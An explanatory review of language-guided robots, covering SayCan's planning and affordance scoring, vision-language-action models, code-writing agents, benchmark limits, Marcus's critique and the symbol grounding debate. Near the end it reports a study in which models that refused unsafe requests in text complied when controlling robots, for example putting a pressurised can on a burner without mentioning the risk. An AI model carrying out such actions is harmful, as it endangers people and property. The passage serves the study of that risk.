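# Language-guided robots beyond simple tasks: understanding, failure on harder problems, and evaluation

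## How a robot turns an instruction into movement

A language-guided robot takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out its own movements. Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots either follow one narrow, repetitive sequence programmed by engineers or are steered by a person using remote control. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Google began connecting robots to large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. By late 2026, Google's models were controlling the whole bodies of humanoid robots, and general-purpose language models were controlling robot arms without any training on the specific task.

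*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Google's SayCan system, opens with a kitchen request, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model with no connection to a robot may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the room has none or the robot can't work one. SayCan produced four lines: find a sponge, pick up the sponge, bring it to you, done. A sequence like this is called a plan. Each line before "done" names a skill, a short behaviour the robot has already learned. The number of steps a task needs is its horizon.

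Each skill runs on a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. For "pick up the sponge", SayCan's policy takes in the camera image and a numerical encoding of the phrase. It outputs a position and tilt for the hand, a command to open or close the gripper, a shift and a turn for the wheeled base, and, when the skill is over, a signal to stop. Lower-level controllers convert these targets into currents for the motors. The policy issues a new command for each new camera image, gradually moving the hand toward the sponge.

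In a closed loop, the robot observes the result of each step before it chooses the next. A robot can get frequent feedback within each skill but little between skills, as SayCan did. After each skill, the system added that skill's name to the text of the plan and moved on. The planning stage received information about the kitchen only through updated estimates of which skills could currently succeed, and Ahn and colleagues concede that this might not be enough after a skill fails.

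### Choosing from a list of skills

SayCan is the standard example of the oldest of three designs, in which a language model picks skills from a fixed list. The model receives the user's instruction and the names of the skills. For each step, the system computes how probable each name is as the next line of the plan, combines that with the robot's chance of carrying out the skill at that moment, and runs the skill with the highest combined score. The plan can't include using a vacuum cleaner, because no skill on the list mentions one.

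The language model, Google's PaLM, had no robot training; a few example plans in its prompt were enough to set the format. The movements came from separate policies, which Ahn and colleagues trained for 551 skills across 17 objects. They used both behavioural cloning, which copies human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a skill repeatedly, here mostly in simulation, and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The cloned policies succeeded more often, but reinforcement learning also produced the estimates of whether a skill would work.

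Knowledge of words came from web text, knowledge of movement came from skill training, and only the skill labels connected the two. Swapping the policies behind "pick up the sponge" and "open the drawer" would not have changed PaLM's own scores.

The design is still in use. In a demonstration in Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a language model fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The model also uses video to assess whether a task is finished, which gives it more feedback than SayCan had.

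### From images and words straight to movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, without using the list. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and the approach. It started from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures in text, and wrote movements as text too.

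When asked "what action should the robot take?", RT-2 outputs eight whole numbers. One marks whether the task is over, three shift the hand along the three axes of space, three rotate it, and one sets the gripper. Each range of movement is divided into 256 values, and each value takes over one token (a unit of text) in the model's vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues also trained a variant to write a short plan before the numbers. One of their training examples pairs the instruction "I'm hungry" with the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" and the action 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. After the robot makes the small movement, the camera takes another picture and the model runs again. A single task might take dozens of these rounds, according to Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026). The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was far too big for a computer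 on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second.

Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on recordings of robots at work together with the web images and text used to train the original model. Lee reports that people made the recordings by steering 13 robots through kitchen tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months. His best example of the benefit of combining the data is the command "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot moved the can to the singer's photograph, although none of the robot recordings had anything to do with her. It had learned her face from the web data and how to grasp and push from the kitchen recordings. Brohan and colleagues state that the web data taught the robot no new motions but let it use the ones it had in new situations.

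A few coarse commands a second are enough to move a can but not to fold a shirt. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the first VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, keeps the pretrained vision-language model but generates actions with a second, smaller network instead of writing them as numbers in text. The model takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the angles of the robot's joints, and outputs a chunk of 50 future actions. The small network starts with random noise and corrects it in ten steps until it resembles the actions people took in similar situations, a technique called flow matching. This allows up to 50 commands a second. The hardest tasks in the paper take 5 to 20 minutes, so each could involve 15,000 to 60,000 commands. A plan for the same task might have a dozen lines, so a horizon means little unless we define what counts as a step. Physical Intelligence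 trained the model on about 10,000 hours of its own demonstrations, plus public data.

Planning has since returned in a layer above the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's system handles the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". A reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then gives the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and may also spell out primitive motions ("close the gripper") before it moves. Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, keeps this division, with a VLA that controls a humanoid from feet to fingertips. So does the model that Parada (2026) announced that November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In its trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the reasoning model tracked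 the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

This is much like SayCan, except that the planner gives the policy open-ended phrases. These may leave out details the policy needs. For example, "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The π0.7 system therefore also generates a picture of how the scene should look a moment later and gives it to the policy.

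### Writing the control code

A coding agent is a general-purpose language model that controls a robot by writing and running code and looking at the results. It receives the instruction, the sensor readings and a description of the available functions, and writes a program. For the spilled drink, the program might locate the sponge in the colour image, read its distance from a depth camera, compute a grasp, move the hand there and check a new image to see whether the hand is holding the sponge.

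In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build such a program for a two-armed robot. The program used an existing model to outline the named object, built a three-dimensional scene and planned a path for the arm. One engineer did in a couple of evenings what had once taken several engineers several months. The program was good at finding the right object but failed almost every time on awkwardly shaped ones such as clamps, because a human or machine still has to anticipate each case.

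The language model is not trained on the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) already described control through generated code with no fine-tuning on robot action data. Knowledge of words again comes from general training, but the source of the knowledge of movement is harder to identify. Some of it is geometry and programming that the model absorbed from text, some comes from trial and error on the robot, and a good deal is in functions that people wrote beforehand. In *CaP-X* (2026), a test of 12 models, success fell as the researchers removed these human-made building blocks.

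Agents can write some of those blocks themselves. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), they write, test and revise a lasting collection of tools. During a task, the model picks a tool, fills in its settings, checks the outcome and decides again. SayCan also chooses from a list, but here the agents can add to it. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes a smaller version on a single workstation, where a model starts from a written procedure for one object and adds the code needed for a different object.

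A "coding agent" can do more than write code to control a robot. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose among three approaches: write a program, train a policy in simulation, or issue the movements directly. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines the last approach, direct control, as a general model outputting numerical commands as text, turn by turn, based on an instruction, an image and the history so far. By this definition, direct control is almost the same as RT-2, but without the fine-tuning on demonstrations. The choice of approach can affect performance. When Toropov let GPT-6 Astra steer from images instead of writing the program in advance, success on his harder test rose from 30% to 90%.

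### Learning by imitation

SayCan's cloned skills, RT-2 and π0 all depend on imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task, and the recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with the command the person gave. Training then adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the recorded commands. In the notation of Ai and colleagues, slightly simplified, it looks for the parameters θ that

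maximize the average over the data of log π_θ(a | o, C)

where π_θ is the policy, a the next chunk of recorded actions, o the recent camera images and joint positions, and C the context, which in the simplest case is just the instruction.

The formula has no term for whether the fridge door ended up open, or for whether the policy connects the word "fridge" to the fridge. If every recording with a fridge in view carried the instruction to open it, a policy could ignore the instruction and do just as well in training.

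It also treats every recording as an example to copy, which is a problem when some are slow or clumsy. Ai and colleagues address this by adding labels for speed, quality and mistakes to the context C. The policy can then learn from failures, and the operator can request a fast, high-quality, mistake-free run when performance matters.

A policy that learns by copying examples is reliable only in situations similar to those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which people test or use it, and it can be small or large. Even the "seen" tasks in RT-2's tests involved some shift, because the position of the objects and the time of day varied.

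A robot can also cause the shift itself. Suppose its hand brushes the sponge and pushes it against the wall. The camera now shows a scene that no demonstrator produced, so the next command is partly a guess, and a bad guess takes the scene even further from the demonstrations. Black and colleagues note that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a robot learns little from them about how to recover from one. They therefore trained first on broad, messier data that included corrections, and then on a polished set for the particular task.

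### What a benchmark such as LIBERO measures

Much of the published evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a suite of 130 simulated tabletop tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. A simulated arm follows one-sentence instructions to move bowls and groceries, open drawers or turn on a stove. Researchers mostly report results on four groups of ten tasks. One group varies only the layout of the objects, another only the objects, and a third only the goal. The tasks in the fourth group take more steps.

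Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Researchers usually train the policy on the demonstrations for a group of tasks, then run it on the same tasks from slightly different starting positions. The simulator checks whether the goal is met at the end of each attempt, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed.

This kind of test is easy to run and repeat, and it measures how reliably a policy reproduces tasks that people have shown it, under small variations. It is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in a new kitchen. By contrast, Wang and colleagues removed the demonstrations and expert policies from the benchmarks they adapted for coding agents, so that an agent couldn't copy a known solution.

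### More steps, less familiar content, finer control

A task can be harder than the ones a robot was trained on in three ways. It can have more steps, such as clearing twelve dishes instead of two. It can be less familiar, with an odd sponge, a strange kitchen or an instruction worded differently. Or it can demand finer physical control. Tying a knot in a rope is a single step with an ordinary object, but it is much harder for a robot than carrying the rope across the room.

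The Gemini Robotics Team tests three kinds of unfamiliarity: changes in how the scene looks, changes in how the instruction is worded, and changes that require the robot to adapt its motion, such as a different starting position. The team also tests new tasks in new places, which combine all three.

Fine control depends partly on what the robot can sense. Wang and colleagues ran the same tasks twice, once with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts, and once with only the robot's own sensors and, by default, no restarts. Stages that needed precision were much harder in the second.

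Published tests often change several sources of difficulty at once. Black and colleagues test robots on an easy and a hard version of clearing a table. The hard version has more objects, places some of them in each other's way, and includes some that were absent from the first stage of training. It is a sensible test of a product, but a lower score on it doesn't show whether length, novelty or dexterity caused the drop.

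Three questions remain about all of these robots. The first is whether a robot that obeys "pick up the sponge" connects the words with the object and the action, or only with a practised motion. The second is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks become longer, less familiar or more delicate. The third is whether anyone can predict when watching a robot will no longer be enough to judge its success. In SayCan's tests, an attempt counted as a success when two of three people who had watched the robot agreed that it was one.

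## SayCan: choosing steps that are useful and possible

Ahn and colleagues released SayCan in April 2022 with a language model called FLAN, then switched to the larger PaLM that August. SayCan's scores are now out of date, but the system is still worth studying because it computes how useful a step would be separately from how likely the robot is to complete it. When a plan failed, the researchers could often tell which estimate was wrong.

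### One round of the loop

SayCan starts with an instruction, an empty plan and the list of skills. Then it repeats four steps:

1. The language model takes the instruction and the plan so far, and gives each skill's description a probability of being the next line.
2. An affordance function estimates how likely each skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill.
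4. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, and the system adds its description to the plan.

"Done" is on the list too, and the loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

In SayCan, the language model only scores skill descriptions that people wrote in advance, instead of composing its own text. Each score is the product of the probabilities of the description's successive words, so it depends on the wording. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelled skill name, or "a" where "an" belongs, can distort the scores.

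SayCan is also slow, because it must score every description at every step. *LLM-Planner* (2022) tested a version of SayCan in a simulated household and counted 22 calls to the language model per task, compared with 7 for its own planner, which writes out a plan directly. *CAPE* (2022) used a simulated home with more than 50,000 possible pairings of object and action. That was too many to score, so it cut the list to at most 1,500 for SayCan to choose from.

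### Why the two numbers are multiplied

What the robot needs to know is how likely a skill is to bring it closer to fulfilling the instruction. Ahn and colleagues write this, in slightly simplified notation, as

p(progress | instruction, state, skill) ∝ p(success | state, skill) × p(description | instruction)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the state is the current situation of the robot and the kitchen.

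The formula assumes that the robot makes progress only if the skill succeeds and was the right next step. Call the chance of success a, and the chance that the skill was the right next step u. The robot makes progress with probability u if the skill succeeds and makes none if it fails, so the total chance of progress is a × u + (1 − a) × 0, or a × u.

The formula simplifies by giving every failed step a weight of zero, whether a failed grasp leaves the sponge where it was or knocks it behind the counter. It also uses the probability of a piece of text as a stand-in for the probability that a step is right, and the two aren't quite the same. If the user asks for fruit, the probability is split between "find an apple" and "find an orange", although either would do.

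The chance of success comes from a value function, which is trained by reinforcement learning to predict the average reward from the current state. Since the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that average is the share of attempts that succeed, so in principle a value of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success.

### The spilled drink, with numbers

Suppose a user has spilled a drink, and the sponge is on a counter across the room. The numbers below are invented, but Ahn and colleagues show a run with the same pattern, in which the language model gave its highest score to "pick up the sponge" and the robot went to find a sponge instead.

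| Option | Language score | Chance of success now | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| find a coke can | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |
| put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

"Pick up the sponge" is a sensible response to "I spilled my drink", but the language model can't determine from the text that the sponge is out of reach. The affordance function uses the camera image, which shows no sponge, so SayCan scores "find a sponge" much higher.

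In the next round, the robot is at the counter. The plan now contains "find a sponge", so the language score for picking it up rises to, say, 0.85. The chance of success rises to 0.90, and the product to 0.765. The system also lowers the affordance of any skill the robot has just completed, so that it doesn't look for the sponge again. The robot picks up the sponge and brings it to the user. "Done" then scores highest because no other skill is a plausible next line.

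### What the affordance numbers were in practice

The working system estimated the probability of success more crudely than the formula suggests. For picking things up, Ahn and colleagues had to rescale the value function's output to use it as a probability. They set values of 0.2 and below to 0, set values of 0.5 and above to 1, and scaled the values in between linearly, so 0.215 becomes 0.05 and 0.47 becomes 0.90. The value function also estimated success for the reinforcement-learning policy, although the cloned policy moved the arm.

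The other skills had no learned affordance. "Find a sponge" meant driving to a known position, and its affordance depended on distance, on a scale that ran to 100 metres, so in a kitchen it was always close to 1. "Put down" was fixed at 1, on the grounds that the language model could infer from the plan whether the robot was holding anything. "Done" was fixed at 0.1, so that the system would choose it when nothing else was feasible.

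The product is therefore better read as a ranking than as a probability. The ranking is still useful because the largest correction needed is the one in the example, where the robot would otherwise try to grasp an object that isn't there.

SayCan's ranking also ignores whether a step leaves later steps possible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must use a hook to drag a distant object within reach. Where it grasps the hook determines whether the later pull will work. SayCan's estimate for "pick up the hook" covers only the picking up, so a grasp that ruins the next step scores as well as one that allows it. The Text2Motion planner chooses the whole sequence before the robot moves, and takes later steps into account when selecting each grasp. It solved 82% of the paper's tabletop tasks, against 13% for earlier language-based planners. Lin and colleagues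 had chosen tasks with dependencies of this kind, and fetching a sponge has few. But they also object that nobody can check the full plan before the robot starts, because SayCan commits to one step at a time, and this applies to kitchen tasks too.

### The kitchen test

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, first in the replica office kitchen where it had been trained, then in the real kitchen, with 15 objects and five known locations. The plan success rate is the share of instructions for which the chosen steps would be right if each were carried out. The execution success rate is the share that the robot fulfilled. The two-out-of-three rule for raters applied to both rates.

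In the training kitchen the PaLM version planned 84% of the instructions correctly and executed 74%. Every family of instructions tests something different:

| Family | Example | Number | Plan | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single step | "let go of the coke can" | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract nouns | "bring me a fruit" | 15 | 67% | 47% |
| Abstract verbs | "restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 15 | 100% | 93% |
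| Structured language | "move the rice chips to the far counter" | 15 | 93% | 87% |
| Embodiment | the same request from different starting states | 11 | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | "Redbull is my favorite drink, can I have one please?" | 15 | 87% | 87% |
| Long-horizon | "bring me an apple, a coke, and water bottle" | 15 | 73% | 47% |
| All | | 101 | 84% | 74% |

In the real kitchen, the robot planned 81% of tasks correctly and executed 60%. Moving there from the training kitchen barely affected its choice of steps but made it worse at carrying them out. The change was small, since the training kitchen was a copy of the real one.

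The gap between planning and execution was largest for long-horizon instructions. The robot planned 11 of the 15 correctly and completed 7. Across all the other instruction families, it completed 68 of the 74 instructions it had planned correctly.

The gap between planning and execution was wider on the drawer tasks. Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening, closing and filling a drawer, along with a few example plans. The system then planned all three test instructions correctly every time, but the robot completed only 33% of its attempts. It hid the 7up in the drawer 83% of the time, restocked the coke 17% of the time, and never managed to restock both coke and pepsi. Usually it failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully. The affordance function did not predict these failures because it was a simple rule that treated every drawer skill as possible if the robot was next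 to the drawer.

*RT-1* (2022) provides a cleaner test of how much depended on the skills, because it kept SayCan's planning method and changed the policies that carried out the steps. The robots were given long-horizon instructions in a kitchen they had not trained in. Although the plans were right 87% of the time with every policy, execution succeeded 0% of the time with one policy, 13% with another, and 67% with RT-1, the researchers' own.

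### How the plans went wrong

Most of the failed long-horizon plans stopped too soon. When asked for two things, the robot would deliver the first, and the system would then choose "done". This happened even though "done" has a fixed affordance of 0.1, which means the system chooses it over a skill that is certain to succeed only if the language model rates "done" more than ten times as probable.

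One likely cause is the prompt. Ahn and colleagues gave the language model 17 example plans, and in most of them the robot handles a single object and finishes, which can teach the model to stop after one object. But the model needed examples to learn to stop. In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions, it produced a correct plan that also ended properly 10% of the time with no examples, 64% with one and 88% with all 17.

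Affordances could sometimes prevent the robot from stopping too early. In one run, the robot had delivered a coke but still had to bring the user a different soda. The language model gave "done" a fairly high score, but "done" had a low affordance, so the robot went for a pepsi instead. In another run, a nine-step plan nearly ended at step five.

Negation caused a different sort of error. When asked for "something that isn't an apple", SayCan had trouble avoiding the apple, a weakness that Ahn and colleagues attribute to language models of the time. It also struggled with descriptions that require a fact about the object, such as a drink with caffeine. Both problems occur in the abstract-noun instructions, which helps explain that family's low score. Having the model write a short explanation before the plan seemed to help. For "bring me something that isn't a fruit", one of the new example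 explanations names an energy bar as the choice before any steps are listed. The evidence for this improvement is a set of sample runs rather than a success rate.

Overall, Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. These shares are rough. The researchers report the same split for the earlier FLAN version, which had almost twice as many errors, and 65% of PaLM's 16 failed plans would be 10.4 plans. The split excludes failures of movement, such as the half-open drawer, where the plan was right.

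### Removing one half at a time

When the robot ignored affordances and took the step with the highest language score, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67% with PaLM and from 70% to 38% with FLAN. In *Towards Helpful Robots*, Ichter and Hausman (2022) say that affordances halved the errors, which is right for PaLM, where 33% of plans were wrong without affordances and 16% with them.

The full system had a smaller advantage in a second comparison. Ahn and colleagues let PaLM write its plan freely, then matched each line to the skill with the closest meaning. This version also used no affordances, and 74% of its plans were correct, ten percentage points below the full system.

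The gain was that small partly because most of the instructions hardly needed affordances. "Find it, pick it up, bring it" is the right order in almost any kitchen, and the prompt was full of such plans. The embodiment family is a better test because the correct plan depends on the robot's starting state, such as being at the far counter with the can already in its hand. Free writing got 36% of those plans right with PaLM and none with FLAN, while the full system got 64% right with either model.

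The matching step also lost information. One request was for a healthy drink and snack, and the model wrote "find a drink". The closest skill was "find a coke can", because the matching used only that line, which left out the word "healthy". SayCan's scoring uses the whole instruction at every step.

Removing the language model hurt performance far more. When Ahn and colleagues gave the instructions directly to the cloned policies, the robot completed none of them. The policies had learned a fixed set of commands, so they failed even on simple requests that were worded differently. When the researchers first matched each instruction to the nearest known command, the robot completed 60% of the single-step requests but none of the others, which came to 9% of all instructions.

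So the language model was indispensable, while affordances corrected a minority of plans. Affordances still matter, because a robot that keeps trying to pick up a sponge that isn't there is useless even if it understands the instruction. They would probably have corrected a larger share of plans in a test with more varied starting states.

### Replacing FLAN with PaLM

The August 2022 update changed the language model but not the robot's skills. Ahn and colleagues took the robot's improved performance as evidence that a better language model is enough to make a better robot, and hoped that robotics and language research could "scale together". Ichter and Hausman wrote that robotics could "ride the wave of progress" in language models.

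The counts behind the percentages show where the gains were:

| Family | Correct plans, FLAN → PaLM | Executions, FLAN → PaLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single step (15) | 10 → 15 | 10 → 15 |
| Abstract nouns (15) | 9 → 10 | 8 → 7 |
| Abstract verbs (15) | 12 → 15 | 10 → 14 |
| Structured language (15) | 15 → 14 | 13 → 13 |
| Embodiment (11) | 7 → 7 | 6 → 6 |
| Crowd-sourced (15) | 11 → 13 | 10 → 13 |
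| Long-horizon (15) | 7 → 11 | 5 → 7 |
| All (101) | 71 → 85 | 62 → 75 |

Failed plans fell from 30 to 16, so "errors halved" is fair for planning. Failed executions fell only by a third, from 39 to 26. The largest gain in execution came from single-step requests, which only require recognising, for example, that "let go of the coke can" means "put down the coke can". Long-horizon tasks accounted for two of the 13 extra successes. Results for the embodiment family did not change, which makes sense if its failures came mainly from the affordances, as Ahn and colleagues reported for the FLAN version.

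These differences could be luck. Suppose the two models were equally good at long-horizon plans, and a coin toss settled each instruction on which they differed. In the case most favourable to PaLM, it got four plans right that the other model got wrong, and the reverse never happened. Four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. For the two extra executions, only two tosses need to match, which happens half the time. The drop from 8 to 7 on abstract nouns is too small to mean anything by itself.

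The full set of 101 is more informative. Assuming the runs are independent, two equally good planners would differ by 14 or more about 3% of the time, and two equally good robots by 13 or more about 7% of the time. It's reasonable to believe that PaLM planned better, and likely that the robot did better as a result. The test can't show how large the benefit is for long tasks, where the hope that robots will improve as language models do matters most.

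*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that it takes about 100 real runs to estimate a single success rate to within ten points, and 57 matched pairs of runs to detect a 20-point difference between two policies. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs per policy. SayCan's 101 runs are enough to estimate its overall success rate to within ten points, but no single instruction family has nearly enough runs for any of these purposes. The test was not careless by the field's standards, since *PhAIL* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 runs per condition is still typical.

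The prompt also matters. In the comparison in *RT-1*, correct long-horizon plans rose from 73% to 87% with a slightly different prompt and the same language model. That is about half the gain from replacing FLAN with PaLM.

It's also unclear that size was the reason for the improvement. Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 300* (2022), concluded that "bigger is better", since PaLM has 540 billion parameters and FLAN 137 billion. But the two models also differ in their training data. Ahn and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM, generating plans freely, without affordances. PaLM got 38% of the plans right with 8 billion parameters, 72% with 62 billion, and 74% with 540 billion. FLAN got 43% in the same test, although it is more than twice as large as the middle PaLM. Size mattered a great deal up to 62 billion parameters and hardly at all after that, at least on these instructions. Something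 about PaLM other than its size probably explains most of its lead over FLAN.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, responded to SayCan in a 2022 essay. He called it an impressive demonstration but doubted that anyone should build robots this way. Several of his claims can be checked against the published results.

Marcus wrote that the robot "only had to deal with 6 verbs", while people understand thousands. Ahn and colleagues give the same figure for the robot's skills, which in the main test came down to going somewhere, picking something up and putting it down. The robot also handled requests that used other verbs, such as "compost", "recycle" and "restock", and PaLM planned all 15 of the abstract-verb instructions correctly. It also planned eight of nine requests in Chinese, French and Spanish. The language model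 could therefore reduce many verbs to a few skills, but the robot couldn't do anything those skills didn't cover. Ahn and colleagues agree with Marcus on this point, and name the range of skills as the system's main bottleneck.

Marcus also wrote that performance was around 75% in the best case and 0% on some actions. The 75% is actually the average for the training kitchen. The robot reached 100% on single-step requests, and the 60% from the real kitchen would have supported his point better. The 0% was for restocking two drinks in the drawer, which is a particular combination of actions, so it doesn't show that the robot always failed at any one action. Marcus asked readers to imagine a home robot that succeeds three times out of four at lifting a grandfather into bed. His conclusion still holds, because even the corrected figures don't show that SayCan is fit for that task.

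His prediction that more options would mean worse performance is harder to judge. Adding the drawer skills to SayCan did not visibly harm planning, but only three instructions tested this. In support of the prediction, Ahn and colleagues attribute the FLAN version's weakness on nouns to the number of objects and locations, compared with only six verbs. But those instructions also contained the negations and the caffeine, so the number of options may not be the cause.

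Experiments with software agents, which choose among named skills without a robot, give mixed results on how accuracy changes as the list of skills grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that two GPT-4o models chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20, but about 20% of the time from a list of 200. In the tests behind *Skill-Use* (2026), accuracy dropped between one skill and ten, then changed little up to 30. When those agents failed, they usually called no skill, which is a bit like SayCan's premature "done". If every object in the kitchen had its own "find", "pick up" and "put down", SayCan's list had about 50 entries, more than the second study covered. SayCan also had some protection that these agents lacked, because its affordances nearly rule out "pick up" for any object that isn't in view.

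A longer list of skills needn't make the robot's movements worse either. The policy in *RT-1* learned more than 700 instructions and succeeded on 97% of the 200 or so familiar ones its researchers tested. Marcus was right that adding options makes choosing harder, but how much harder depends on how similar the options are and on what else narrows the choice.

Marcus's most serious objection was about safety. SayCan checks whether an action is feasible, and he pointed out that putting the cat in the dishwasher may be feasible. His objection is sound because the formula has a term for usefulness and a term for success, but none for harm. If the language model misreads "it" in an instruction as the cat, a high chance of success makes the robot more likely to put the cat in the dishwasher.

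Ichter and Hausman presented the design as a safety benefit because the language model can only choose from responses that people selected in advance, and because users can inspect the scores. Limiting the choices does offer some protection. SayCan had no skill for picking up a cat, for example, and raters had removed training runs in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed other objects. But harmless skills can still combine into a harmful sequence, such as picking up a pressurised can and putting it down on a lit burner. Inspecting the scores helps only if someone does it before the robot acts. The design also gives the language model almost no way to refuse an instruction, other than rating "done" highly at the first step.

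*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested the objection on current models, with instructions that a robot could carry out but shouldn't. It used code and direct control instead of SayCan's scoring. Seven models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of them refused 18% of 612 attempts. Every model refused less often when controlling a robot than in text. The test has only five tasks, each with one wording, so the exact rates could change with different scenes.

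One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. When asked about it in text, the models warned of an explosion. But in 174 runs on the real robot where they complied with the instruction, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire.

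## Whether a robot understands the actions it names

The models that put a can of compressed air on a burner could also warn, in text, that the can might explode. "Understand" can refer to at least four abilities, and whether the models understood the action depends on which one is meant.

Given the instruction "pick up the sponge", a system might describe the action and the scene correctly, for example by reporting that the gripper is still empty. It might predict the action's effects, such as a wet patch on the counter. It might respond correctly to changes, by moving the arm elsewhere if the instruction says "cup" or if someone moves the sponge. Or it might have internal states that represent where the sponge is and whether the gripper holds it, and use those states to produce the movement.

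A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. The compressed-air models could describe the action and predict its effect, but their behaviour didn't change accordingly. SayCan's value function could predict from the camera image whether a grasp would succeed, but it couldn't describe anything. A lookup table that pairs every known instruction and scene with a recorded motion would respond correctly to all of them, although nothing in it represents a sponge. It would fail on any scene it doesn't contain, so internal states matter for predicting how a robot will behave outside its tests.

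A model's internal activity can also contain information that is missing from its answers. *CueClash* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a fact from a network's internal activity, on a small vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-4B. The probe recovered the relative depth of the objects in a picture with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The model's answers and its map of the scene kept far less of the layout. But the same kind of formula reached 0.87 using only two-dimensional measurements of the picture, so the model may have added little. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses that information.

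### Whether cameras and motors are enough

The philosophical dispute predates these robots. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook and a supply of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, and that running a program therefore can't be enough for understanding.

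One response, which Searle calls the robot reply, is that the computer needs a body to understand. Inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answers, first, that people who give this reply already concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, because they add a causal connection to the world. Second, he argues that the connection doesn't help, because he could sit inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would drive the motors, but he wouldn't know this and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

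PaLM, SayCan's language model, was in much the same position, since it handled only text, although some of that text started the motors.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into a problem that engineers could work on. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compares a pure symbol system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He proposes that some symbols must name categories that the system can pick out through its senses. The system learns the features that members of a category share and other things lack, and Harnad suggests using neural networks for this. Other symbols can then get their meaning from these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes".

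On this view it isn't enough to attach a camera to a finished symbol system, because picking out the right objects is the hard part. But Harnad also thinks Searle's answer to the robot reply fails against a robot whose symbols are built up from its sensing. In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), he points out that Searle can follow the program's rules but can't turn light into signals by following rules. If sensing is part of what produces understanding, the man in the room isn't doing everything the robot does. This is the strongest reply to Searle, although it doesn't explain why sensing should make the difference.

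Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived the argument and applied it to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Their example is a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

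Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill object in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that many meaningful words have nothing to point to. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, and that a model can recover some of those roles from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that reference matters, but argue that training can connect a model's internal states to the world through the people who wrote the text and judged the outputs. They argue that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

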